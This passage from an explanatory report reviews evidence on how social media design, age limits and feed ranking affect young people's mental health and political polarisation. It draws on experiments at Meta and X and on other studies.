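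Parents who organise a pact may also do other things, such as limiting tablets or dealing with a child's troubles without asking the school for help. Veramendi acknowledges that engaged parents could account for some of the result, but argues that their influence would have to begin in 2024, fall mostly on young children and not affect unrelated health conditions. A change in parenting that started with the campaign would fit this pattern. Schools also have wide discretion over which pupils they record. The disability claims are a useful check, but the study covers only two years and concerns phones, not social media specifically.

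### Age limits in law

Governments have gone further than schools and parents. Veramendi lists the position of four countries in July 2026.

| Country | Minimum age | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | Announced June 2026, for enforcement from 2027 |
| France | 15 | Approved by the National Assembly in January 2026 |
| Denmark | 15 | Government agreed in November 2025 to legislate |

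Australia's age limit has been in force for almost a year. The early evidence that Odgers cites is about whether teenagers get round the law. It is harder to find out whether those who stay off the platforms become happier, because the law applied to every Australian under 16 on the same day and left no similar group to compare them with.

Researchers can partly get round this in two ways. They can compare Australians just under 16 with those just over it, who are alike except that the older ones may hold accounts. This would measure how being allowed an account affects an individual teenager, but it would miss the benefit Haidt and Rausch expect from a whole year group leaving together, since a 16-year-old's friends are mostly close to 16 as well. Researchers can also compare Australia with countries that have no limit. This would capture the group effect only if teenagers in both places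 would otherwise have followed the same trend, the assumption that caused trouble in the Facebook study. A limit could also push children towards less regulated sites, which a survey covering only the big platforms would not detect.

Researchers in Britain have time to prepare, because its restrictions are not due until spring 2027. On 18 November 2026 universities announced research to track them, which Cardiff University's *Impact of social media restrictions on young people's mental health* (2026) calls the world's largest scientific study of its kind. As part of this work, the University of Edinburgh will lead a survey of 4,000 children and their parents before and after the change, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026). The survey will cover mental health, family life, and why and how much the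 children use social media. It belongs to a £9.3 million programme that the health research charity Wellcome is funding.

Comparing the same children before and after the limit would be misleading, because depression becomes more common during the teens. They would probably be unhappier a year later even if the limit helped them. The study can partly correct for this, because it builds on four long-running projects in England, Scotland and Wales. One of them, on the Wirral in north-west England, recruited pregnant women between 2006 and 2008, has followed their children ever since, and is now inviting those children's younger siblings to join. Researchers could then compare a 14-year-old barred from Instagram with an older sibling who was free to use it at the same age. The older siblings' early teens included the pandemic, though, so the younger ones might be happier at 14 even if the law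 did not help them.

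## Whether the design of the platforms does the harm

An age limit keeps children off a platform without changing the platform. Governments could instead make companies change the scrolling, the ranking or the like counts, which would affect everyone who uses it. Whether that would improve anyone's health depends on how much of the harm comes from the design. Much of the public argument is about whether design is the "main cause", but people mean different things by that phrase.

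### Three meanings of "main cause"

"Main cause" can mean something without which the harm would not have happened, the factor that accounts for most cases, or the factor that is easiest to change.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are vulnerable, perhaps because they are already anxious. Its feed is optimised for engagement, and in a year 30% of the vulnerable users and 2% of the others become ill. If the platform had a plain feed instead, 2% of all users would become ill.

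| | Ill among the 200 | Ill among the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised feed | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Plain feed | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Optimised feed, but the 200 are no longer vulnerable | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Replacing the feed prevents 56 of the 76 cases, or 74%, and so does removing the vulnerability. A critic can therefore truthfully blame the feed for 74% of the illness, and the company can blame its users' vulnerability for the same share. The two shares add up to 148% because both count the same 56 people, who would not have fallen ill without both the feed and the vulnerability.

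By the first two meanings, the feed and the vulnerability are equally to blame. They differ only in how easy they are to change. A company can replace its feed with a software update, but nobody has a reliable way to make 200 anxious people less vulnerable, or even to identify them in advance.

The share of cases a plain feed would prevent also depends on how many users are vulnerable. If only 50 of the 1,000 were vulnerable, 34 people would fall ill, and a plain feed would prevent 14 of those cases, or 41%. The original feed would be just as dangerous to each vulnerable person, but it would no longer account for most of the illness. Real changes are also smaller than replacing a whole feed. If removing one feature halved the extra risk to the original 200 vulnerable users, from 28 percentage points to 14, it would prevent 28 of the 76 cases, or 37%.

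To fill in such a table with real numbers, researchers would have to change one design feature, keep the users, their friends and the available posts the same, and then measure health. Very few public studies come close to this.

### What the companies were trying to build

Much of what the public knows about the companies' aims comes from plaintiffs suing them. Six school districts quoted messages from the companies' employees in their *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief asking a federal judge not to dismiss their claims before trial. In March 2026 the plaintiffs filed partly unsealed versions of some Meta exhibits with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so outsiders can check some of the quotations.

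Haidt and Rausch collect striking statements from inside the companies. An email to Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, gave the overall goal as "total teen time spent". A senior data scientist at Meta worried that the push for more visits "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". Two Meta researchers agreed in a chat that Instagram "is a drug" and that "we're basically pushers". At TikTok, an executive said that compulsive use was "baked into" the product, and an internal document described minors as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said publicly in 2017 that its founders had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology".

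This is good evidence that Meta pursued teenagers' time and that some staff at both companies were uneasy about the results. It is weaker evidence about the products' effects on people. The data scientist was voicing a worry, and the two researchers were expressing frustration. TikTok's internal research group wrote that compulsive use "correlates with" anxiety and poorer memory, but outsiders already have correlational evidence of this kind. Lawyers also chose the quotations, and in the TikTok filings they wrote the sentences around them.

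In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), Facebook (now Meta) responded to an earlier leak by saying that some of the leaked research relied on only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect. That is a fair description of interviews and surveys, but the company could have run experiments and published them.

Wanting people's attention isn't wrong in itself, since novelists want it too. It becomes a problem if social media companies get more of people's time than people want to give.

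### Time that people would rather not spend

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises an experiment that the three economists ran in 2020 with 1,933 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and the phone's web browsers.

In one experiment, researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. If use is partly a habit, people who cut back should keep using less after the payments end. They did, though most of the effect faded. Another group got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. A person with perfect self-control would have no use for such a tool, but 89% of this group set limits without being paid to, and participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks.

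| | Paid to cut back | Could set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in use, minutes a day | 56 (39%) | 22 (16%) |
| Six weeks after payments ended | 12 below the control group | |
| Change in overall wellbeing, standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.04, not statistically significant |
| Happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety | No significant change | No significant change |

Most of the gain in wellbeing came from better concentration and less distraction. Participants in both groups also reported less compulsive use, such as staying on the phone longer than they intended.

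Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then used these results in an economic model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. They concluded that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, cause 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% figure measures people's trouble with the apps as they were, though it is often taken as a measure of what addictive design does. The researchers did not alter any app, and a duller product might have caused some of the same trouble. In the same survey, participants said that they exercised and saved too little and ate too much unhealthy food, which recommendation algorithms do not explain. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on two versions of the same app to learn how many of the 48 minutes come from design.

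The estimate could also be out of date. The experiment took place before short video spread across the platforms, and the participants were adults with an average age of 34. Adjusting the sample to match the American population raised the estimate, but the researchers guided people through setting their limits, and they think that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

People can also use something too much and still get a lot from it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year. They estimate that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

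### Addiction or habit

Whether to call this addiction depends on the definition. Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, which the 2020 experiment measured. Psychiatrists also require other signs, such as being unable to stop despite harmful consequences. The DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, lists gambling as a behavioural addiction but not social media use.

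The questionnaire results show how far apart the definitions are. Among the 1,933 participants, 84% often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% at least one sign of severe addiction. But one of the moderate signs was checking the phone on waking, which more than 70% did, and some of them were presumably turning off an alarm. People who prefer the word "habit" have a good case against figures like these, but a weaker one in the case of participants who lost more than an hour and a half a day to self-control problems.

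Meta's staff have disagreed about whether users become addicted. The safety executive who testified in Tennessee doubted that Instagram addicts people, while the data scientist quoted in the school districts' case wrote that some users plainly were addicted. Haidt and Rausch report that 85% of clinicians in a Meta survey agreed that social media can be addictive, though clinicians mostly see people who are having problems.

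A habit can also be harmless. A woman who spends a month finding good gardening accounts will probably use Instagram more the next month, because it has become more useful to her. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song therefore suggest sorting features by whether people would choose them in advance. Suppose a company asked users every Sunday whether they wanted autoplay for the coming week. Autoplay would be engaging if most users kept it and watched more, but addictive in the economists' sense if most turned it off even though they watched more whenever it was on. This test needs no psychiatric diagnosis, and a company could run it on each feature. The economists say the distinction needs more research.

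### Sleep and lost time

The simplest way design could harm people is by keeping them on the app when they would otherwise be asleep, studying or with friends. Infinite scroll and autoplay seem likely to do this because they remove points where a person might stop. No experiment described in this report has turned off either feature on a live platform and measured the effect on sleep.

Some evidence suggests that platform design does harm. According to a filing by Nebraska's attorney general that Haidt and Rausch quote, every participant in a TikTok study said it was especially difficult to manage their time on TikTok compared with other platforms. Since the same people were comparing several apps, weak will cannot explain the difference, though better videos on TikTok might. A TikTok executive said the algorithm kept children watching, and listed sleep, eating and "looking at somebody in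 the eyes" among the things they might be missing.

Trials of cutting back have given mixed results on sleep. In the 2020 experiment, people reported losing less sleep to their phones. The two-week trial by Maerevoet and colleagues tracked students' sleep with a device instead of asking about it and found no improvement, though it excluded anyone taking sleeping medication.

Adding friction comes closest to reversing the effect of endless scrolling. When people open an app they have selected, a tool called one sec makes them wait briefly and asks whether they still want to go in. In a six-week study of 280 users, people turned back on 36% of attempts. Time reports that openings fell by 57% overall, which implies that people also tried to open the apps about a third less often. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) examined 1,039 users over a longer period and found that most used the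 tool for social media and that the pause kept working. When people took breaks from the tool, they used the apps more, but their use fell quickly once they switched it on again.

So a pause of a few seconds can noticeably reduce how often people open an app, and how easy an app is to open affects how much they use it. But these users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut back, and Frederik Riedel, who created it, is one of Haliburton's co-authors. The results also cover only app openings, not mood. When other researchers blocked all mobile internet on people's phones for two weeks, wellbeing, mental health and attention all improved, but the block removed every feature of every app at once, along with email and maps.

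The strictness of a limit may also matter. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could override their limits immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not override them at all. The economists have not yet published a comparison of these groups. Most phones' built-in tools let people override a limit immediately.

### Comparison and like counts

Researchers have tested like counts more directly than any other feature. In theory, a public score under every post invites people to compare themselves with others. Facebook (2020) combined a survey with records of what people had seen, and found that those who saw a larger share of posts with many likes or comments compared themselves with others more. So did people who saw more cheerful posts and spent more time looking at profiles. The records avoid the usual problem of faulty memory, but people already inclined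 to compare themselves with others may also seek out popular accounts.

In 2019 Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in a trial called Project Daisy, which it hoped would relieve teenagers' anxiety. A slide that staff showed Mark Zuckerberg in 2020 read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted on the website of the documentary *Screenagers*. Hiding likes reduced engagement and revenue, according to a case study by Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Instagram eventually made hidden counts an option instead of the default.

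Revenue may not have been the only reason. In internal research that The Wire obtained, most people interviewed in India were firmly against removing the counts. The researchers suggested capping the numbers shown on other people's posts instead.

Project Daisy is the closest research in this area has come to an isolated test of a design feature, and it is evidence against the idea that like counts do much harm. It is not conclusive, because the writer for *Screenagers* could not find out whether Facebook chose at random whose likes to hide, and the result is public only as a line on a slide. Hiding the number also leaves comments, follower counts and photographs in place.

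Smaller studies suggest that likes can both help and harm people. Wallace and Buil (2021), in *Hiding Instagram Likes*, asked 280 American users to imagine getting far more or far fewer likes than they expected, with the count either visible to their followers or hidden. In the title of its announcement, the University of Galway, Wallace's employer, reported that likes can make people less lonely but more unhappy. The study is weak evidence about real disappointment, though, because participants only imagined the likes.

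The harm from social comparison may depend more on what posts are about than on platform features. In *The Impact of Social Comparisons*, Ozimek, Brandenberg and colleagues (2023) showed 409 people Instagram-style material. Wellbeing was lower among those whose material invited them to compare abilities than among those whose material invited them to compare opinions, though no platform feature differed between the two groups. If comparison usually hurts people this way, removing every counter could still leave a teenager feeling inadequate unless the platform also changed which posts she saw.

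### Unpredictable rewards and notifications

The Meta data scientist who worried about addiction compared Instagram to slot machines. A gambler keeps pulling the lever because a win might come at any time, and a user keeps opening Instagram because there might be something good there. If that is right, people should check less when the same rewards arrive on a fixed schedule.

Researchers have tested the effect of platform design only indirectly, through notifications. In one preregistered trial with 205 people, switching notifications off for a week changed neither how often participants checked their phones nor how long they spent on them. Participants felt that their checking was less habitual, but they became more afraid of missing out. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues found that delivering notifications in batches could help.

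Delivering notifications in batches makes the timing of rewards predictable, so the two results together offer some support for the theory. But both trials dealt with phone notifications in general, while the theory is about unpredictable rewards inside the feed, which outsiders have not been able to alter. A user with notifications off can still open TikTok and find that the next video is wonderful or dull. The 2020 experiment's evidence of habit does not settle the matter either, because people also form habits around predictable things, such as morning coffee.

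### What the feed recommends

Outsiders have examined ranking more closely than any other feature. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

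| Engagement-based ranking compared with newest first | Difference, standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
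| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking showed users angrier tweets than their own choice of accounts would have produced. In Twitter's internal tests, it had also made people spend longer on the site. It showed people more of the political tweets they said they did not want, but across all tweets they slightly preferred its choices to the newest ones.

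Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person had rated most highly. It had less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan and had fewer hostile tweets, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

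This study isolates a design feature better than almost any other on the subject, but it measures feelings about individual tweets rather than illness. The participants were adults, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and most teenagers spend their time on other platforms. Finding out whether such feelings add up to lasting hostility would take experiments that change live feeds for weeks or months.

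Researchers have not run a similar test on posts about self-harm or extreme dieting, where a bad recommendation could do the most damage. They could not ethically add such posts to a child's feed, but they could remove them with a browser extension, at least on computers. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* reports that one team has already done this with toxic posts on Facebook and Twitter and measured the effect on people's behaviour and wellbeing.

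Platforms also recommend people to each other, as Snapchat does when its Quick Add feature suggests new contacts. Snap acknowledged in an internal presentation that drug dealers used the app's sharing tools to reach teenagers "they would never encounter in real life", and a consultant who did research for Snap found that disappearing messages "can embolden bullies". Haidt and Rausch take both quotations from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Here the design comes closest to being a necessary cause of the harm, because a dealer cannot sell to a child he has no way of meeting. Explaining this harm also requires no psychological theory, and companies could test a remedy by switching off contact suggestions for a random half of young users and counting reports of abuse.

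### Content, friends and earlier distress

The companies argue that other things do more harm than the design of their platforms. In October 2025, they told the court that the only incidents the school districts had documented arose from what third parties posted or did, according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google, Snap move for judgment against schools* (2025). Some harms fit that description, such as those caused by a classmate's cruel message.

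But a post about self-harm may reach a 14-year-old girl only because someone wrote it and a ranking system recommended it, just as the 56 cases in the example needed both the feed and the vulnerability. So the design may have played a part even though a third party wrote the post. The useful comparison is between what the girl saw and what she would have seen if the platform had not recommended the post.

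Users' own choices also matter more than critics once thought. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube videos through links from other sites or channels they already subscribed to, whereas many people had believed that recommendations led them there step by step. But platforms influence those choices too, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The comparison with a newest-first feed may therefore understate the effect of Twitter's ranking over the years.

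Another rival explanation is that the distress came first. In notes on its own leaked slides, Facebook pointed out that teenagers who were unhappy with their lives were more likely to believe that Instagram harmed their mental health. That is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people to name the cause. The design could still contribute, because it may affect unhappy teenagers most.

People also spend some of their hours on social media because their friends are there. The students who would have paid to switch off Instagram across their campus stayed on it mainly for fear of missing out, and no change to scrolling or autoplay would have removed that reason. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song think overuse and the presence of friends may reinforce each other, though their estimate of 31% leaves this out. A person who overuses an app posts and replies more, which gives her friends more reason to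 use it, and their use then becomes a habit.

None of this shows that content, friends or earlier distress matter more than design. Nobody has published a study that varies content and a design feature separately and measures the effect of each on the same people's mental health, so any claim that one matters more than the other is a guess.

### Tests that only the companies can run

The companies could make that comparison. They routinely refine their products with A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that show users different versions of a feature and record what they do, but they rarely release the results. *The case against efficiency*, a 2026 review of friction in social media, notes that the companies have described some of their tests of friction in blogs and technical reports, and that academics have paid them little attention.

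The companies can run much larger experiments than most university researchers, who cannot recruit the 10,000 people per group needed to detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. A company test with a million users per group could detect an effect of about 0.004. Even if only 1% of those users answered a question about mood, the company would have 10,000 responses per group.

Outside researchers are also limited in the experiments they can run and the records they can see. Browser extensions can change what people see on a computer, but teenagers mostly use social media on phones, where apps such as one sec can only nudge people from outside the platform. Researchers also have no complete record of which posts a platform showed a user, in what order and when, or why the algorithm ranked them as it did. Without that record, they cannot tell whether a girl searched for posts about dieting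 or the feed brought them to her.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song want independent researchers to have broader access to platform data, through voluntary partnerships or legal mandates that protect users' privacy. Records of past A/B tests would be the most valuable, especially if the companies linked them to surveys of mood and sleep. Researchers could then see whether the versions the companies adopted because they increased time spent also made people feel worse, without running a new experiment.

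## Political polarisation and misinformation

In 2020 Meta opened its live feeds to outside academics on a scale no platform had allowed before, and the subject was politics.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, blamed Facebook's feed for America's political troubles. According to Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023), she argued that the company's leaders chose engagement over democracy and wanted them to replace engagement-based ranking with a return to chronological order. On this view, engagement-based ranking rewards insults and shocking claims, so people who want an audience learn to write them. Others think the platforms mostly reflect divisions that come from elsewhere, such as from politicians and cable television, and that false news reaches few people, most of whom were looking for it.

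### What happened when Meta changed the feed

The academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, worked with Meta's researchers to alter the feeds of consenting American users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Meta could reject their designs only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that the company was nevertheless closely involved in shaping the questions and methods.

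*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, directly tests Haugen's remedy. Guess and his colleagues recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and gave a random group of them a newest-first feed. These people spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Neither their political attitudes nor their dislike of the other party measurably changed.

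The team also removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Those users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but again kept the same opinions. Guess discusses both experiments in the Niskanen Center interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

Another experiment tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear only from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from the other side. Only one in five users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Politics made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

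In an experiment with 23,377 users, Nyhan and colleagues ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut those sources' share of the feed from 54% to 36%. Posts from politically neutral sources filled most of the gap. The group reacted more often to the like-minded posts it still saw. The researchers found no change on eight measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

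### The emergency measures

Meta was changing everybody's feed during the chronological-feed study. From about early November 2020 it introduced 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced misinformation in the control group, which was using Facebook's algorithm. Readers of the study could therefore credit the ordinary algorithm with a reduction that came partly from the emergency measures.

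An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 2.0% of an algorithmic feed and 2.5% of a newest-first feed, so the newest-first feed contains a quarter more of this content. According to the estimate Rizoiu cites, the emergency measures cut such content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. If they did not affect the newest-first feed, the algorithmic feed's share would fall to about 1.5%, and the newest-first feed would contain almost two-thirds more.

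The experimenters can reply that both groups lived through the same weeks, so their comparison correctly measures the newest-first feed against the algorithm Meta was running at the time. This defends the result on attitudes well, and that result also covers about six weeks before the measures began. But the experiment cannot show how a newest-first feed compares with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month.

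Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* raises an objection that applies even without the emergency measures. The critics' main charge is that optimising for engagement rewards people for posting divisive things, but changing the feeds of a few thousand readers does not alter what a politician gains by being rude to the other 231 million American adults on Facebook.

### Turning hostility up and down on X

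Researchers have since found ways to experiment without a company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed before it appears on the screen. A language model scored every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers treated posts with at least four of these features as hostile, and such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

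The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. They saw their normal feeds for three days, and then the researchers altered the feeds of a randomly chosen half or so for seven days. Before and after, they rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw hostile posts lower in their feeds ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 4.1. Those shown extra hostile posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). While reading, the first group also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale and the second about five points more, but the effects on mood were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. Neither change measurably affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.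 Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressing that they removed nothing, because of worries about censorship.

Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. One group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day (a 91% cut), while the other saw about four more (a 23% increase). Adding four hostile posts a day therefore seems to have had as large an effect as removing 15. The extra posts always matched the reader's own politics, which may have strengthened their effect. Or the effects may really differ in size, and the wide margins of error hide this.

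### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. They paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

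Turning off the algorithmic feed changed none of the political attitudes the researchers measured, which matches the result at Meta, but turning it on changed some. Among the 1,206 people who had been on the newest-first feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Neither switch affected wellbeing or dislike of the other party.

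To find out why, the researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the newest-first feed, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their newest-first feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the newest-first feeds of people who never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, which would explain why turning it off has so little effect.

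Gauthier and colleagues also offer this as an explanation of the null results at Meta. It is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from users who had opted out of the default feed. These users were older and better educated than the rest, and although the researchers adjusted for that, they may also respond differently to an algorithm in ways no survey recorded. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. Opinions changed but hostility did not increase, so the result gives more support to the worry that whoever controls a feed can sway its readers than to the worry that feeds make people hate each other.

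### Leaving the platforms altogether

Deactivating an account removes the posts of the accounts a person follows as well as the platform's ranking. Economists paid Facebook users to quit for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and found that an index of polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. The fall came mainly from less extreme views on policy and less exposure to partisan news, while dislike of the other party did not fall significantly. Those who quit also knew less about the news, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

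The six-week experiment before the 2020 election was about ten times larger than the 2018 one and found effects close to zero on both partisan dislike and policy views. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce people's knowledge of general news and may have made them less likely to believe false stories circulating online. Gauthier and colleagues point out that it may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The 2018 and 2020 results may differ because people who quit Facebook in the last weeks of a presidential campaign could still hear about it constantly elsewhere.

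### Five alternative feeds

Most earlier experiments on ranking removed something from the feed. In 2024 a group led by Jonathan Stray held a contest for algorithms that would improve it. The researchers took three winning designs, added two of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week.

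The table shows each algorithm's effect relative to the platforms' own rankings. The figures for polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Change to the feed | Polarisation | Quality of experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
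| Political posts swapped for ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Political posts swapped for ones both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| News added from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| **All five together** | **−0.027*** | **−0.038*** | **+0.32*** |

The algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. The gap averaged 40 degrees and has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. The reduction therefore looks large as a reversal of two and a half years of growth, but small as 4% of the gap. About half of the improvement in the index came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether one objects to hostility between partisans or to partisanship itself.

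The polarisation result is also statistically fragile. Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, and a simple correction for testing all ten raises the probability of getting this result by chance from about 0.02 to about 0.2. The finding that people had a slightly worse time holds after the same correction. Four of the five algorithms were designed to produce the polarisation effect, and all five had effects in the expected direction, which supports the result. But they shared one control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be.

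Participants' wellbeing, measured on a standard five-question scale, did not change. The estimated effect was −0.003, and the margin of error excludes effects much larger than 0.04 in either direction. By comparison, leaving Facebook in 2020 produced a gain of 0.06. Participants were also no better at telling real headlines from altered ones, even those who got the extra news.

More surprisingly, participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook, where they averaged about five and a half minutes, and 20 seconds more on X, where they averaged about three. So X's own ranking may not keep people there longest, and a company might be able to reduce hostility without users spending less time on its platform. These figures cover only desktop computers, though, and most people use social media on their phones. Google's Jigsaw unit paid for part of the work and built the classifiers behind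 two of the algorithms.

### How null and positive results can both be right

| Change to the feed | Where and when | People | Lasted | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | about 45,000 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| No reshares | Facebook, 2020 | about 23,000 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Fewer like-minded sources | Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change |
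| Algorithm on or off | X, 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No measurable change |
| Hostile posts moved down or up | X, 2024 | 1,256 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer, 2.5 colder |
| Five alternative rankings | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | 9,386 | up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because some of the null studies could not rule out effects as small as the positive ones. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the standard deviation of the gap between the parties was 35 degrees. If it was similar in 2020, 0.12 standard deviations is about four degrees, or seven years of growth in the gap, so Nyhan and colleagues could have missed a true effect of two degrees.

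The experiments also changed different things. A newest-first feed reorders all posts, political or not. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts by source, so non-political posts from like-minded sources moved down along with the political ones. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only hostile posts, and their volunteers saw far more of these than a typical Facebook user would. Nearly a third of the posts in the volunteers' X feeds were political, compared with about 7% on Facebook. If a third of political posts were hostile on both platforms, hostile posts would make up about 2% of a Facebook feed and 11% of an X feed.

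The choice of outcome also matters. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too settled to change in a few weeks, while views on recent events are easier to change. But Meta's experiments measured some policy views, and those did not change either.

The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results than one might expect. The shortest experiment found the largest effect on hostility, but nobody followed its participants long enough to see whether the effect faded. The six-month experiment found a somewhat smaller effect, which suggests that such effects can last.

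All of these experiments altered some people's feeds while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people would also see calmer posts from friends whose own feeds had changed, and politicians would have less reason to write angry posts. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger benefit. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

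### Division with and without an algorithm

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured behaviours through which ranking could polarise readers. They first showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles in random order. People were about 9% more likely to click on an article than on the one just below it, making the top article about twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. They also preferred articles from their own side. After clicking, about half of those with extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

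The most engagement-heavy ranking gave 101 points for a click followed by a like or share. On average, a click from an extreme reader earned about 50 points, and one from a moderate between 31 and 41. When 1,534 new participants used lists that updated in this way, with separate rankings for left and right, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Under a ranking that only counted everyone's clicks, centrist articles rose to the top. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, but in the researchers' simulations personalisation did more to separate left from right.

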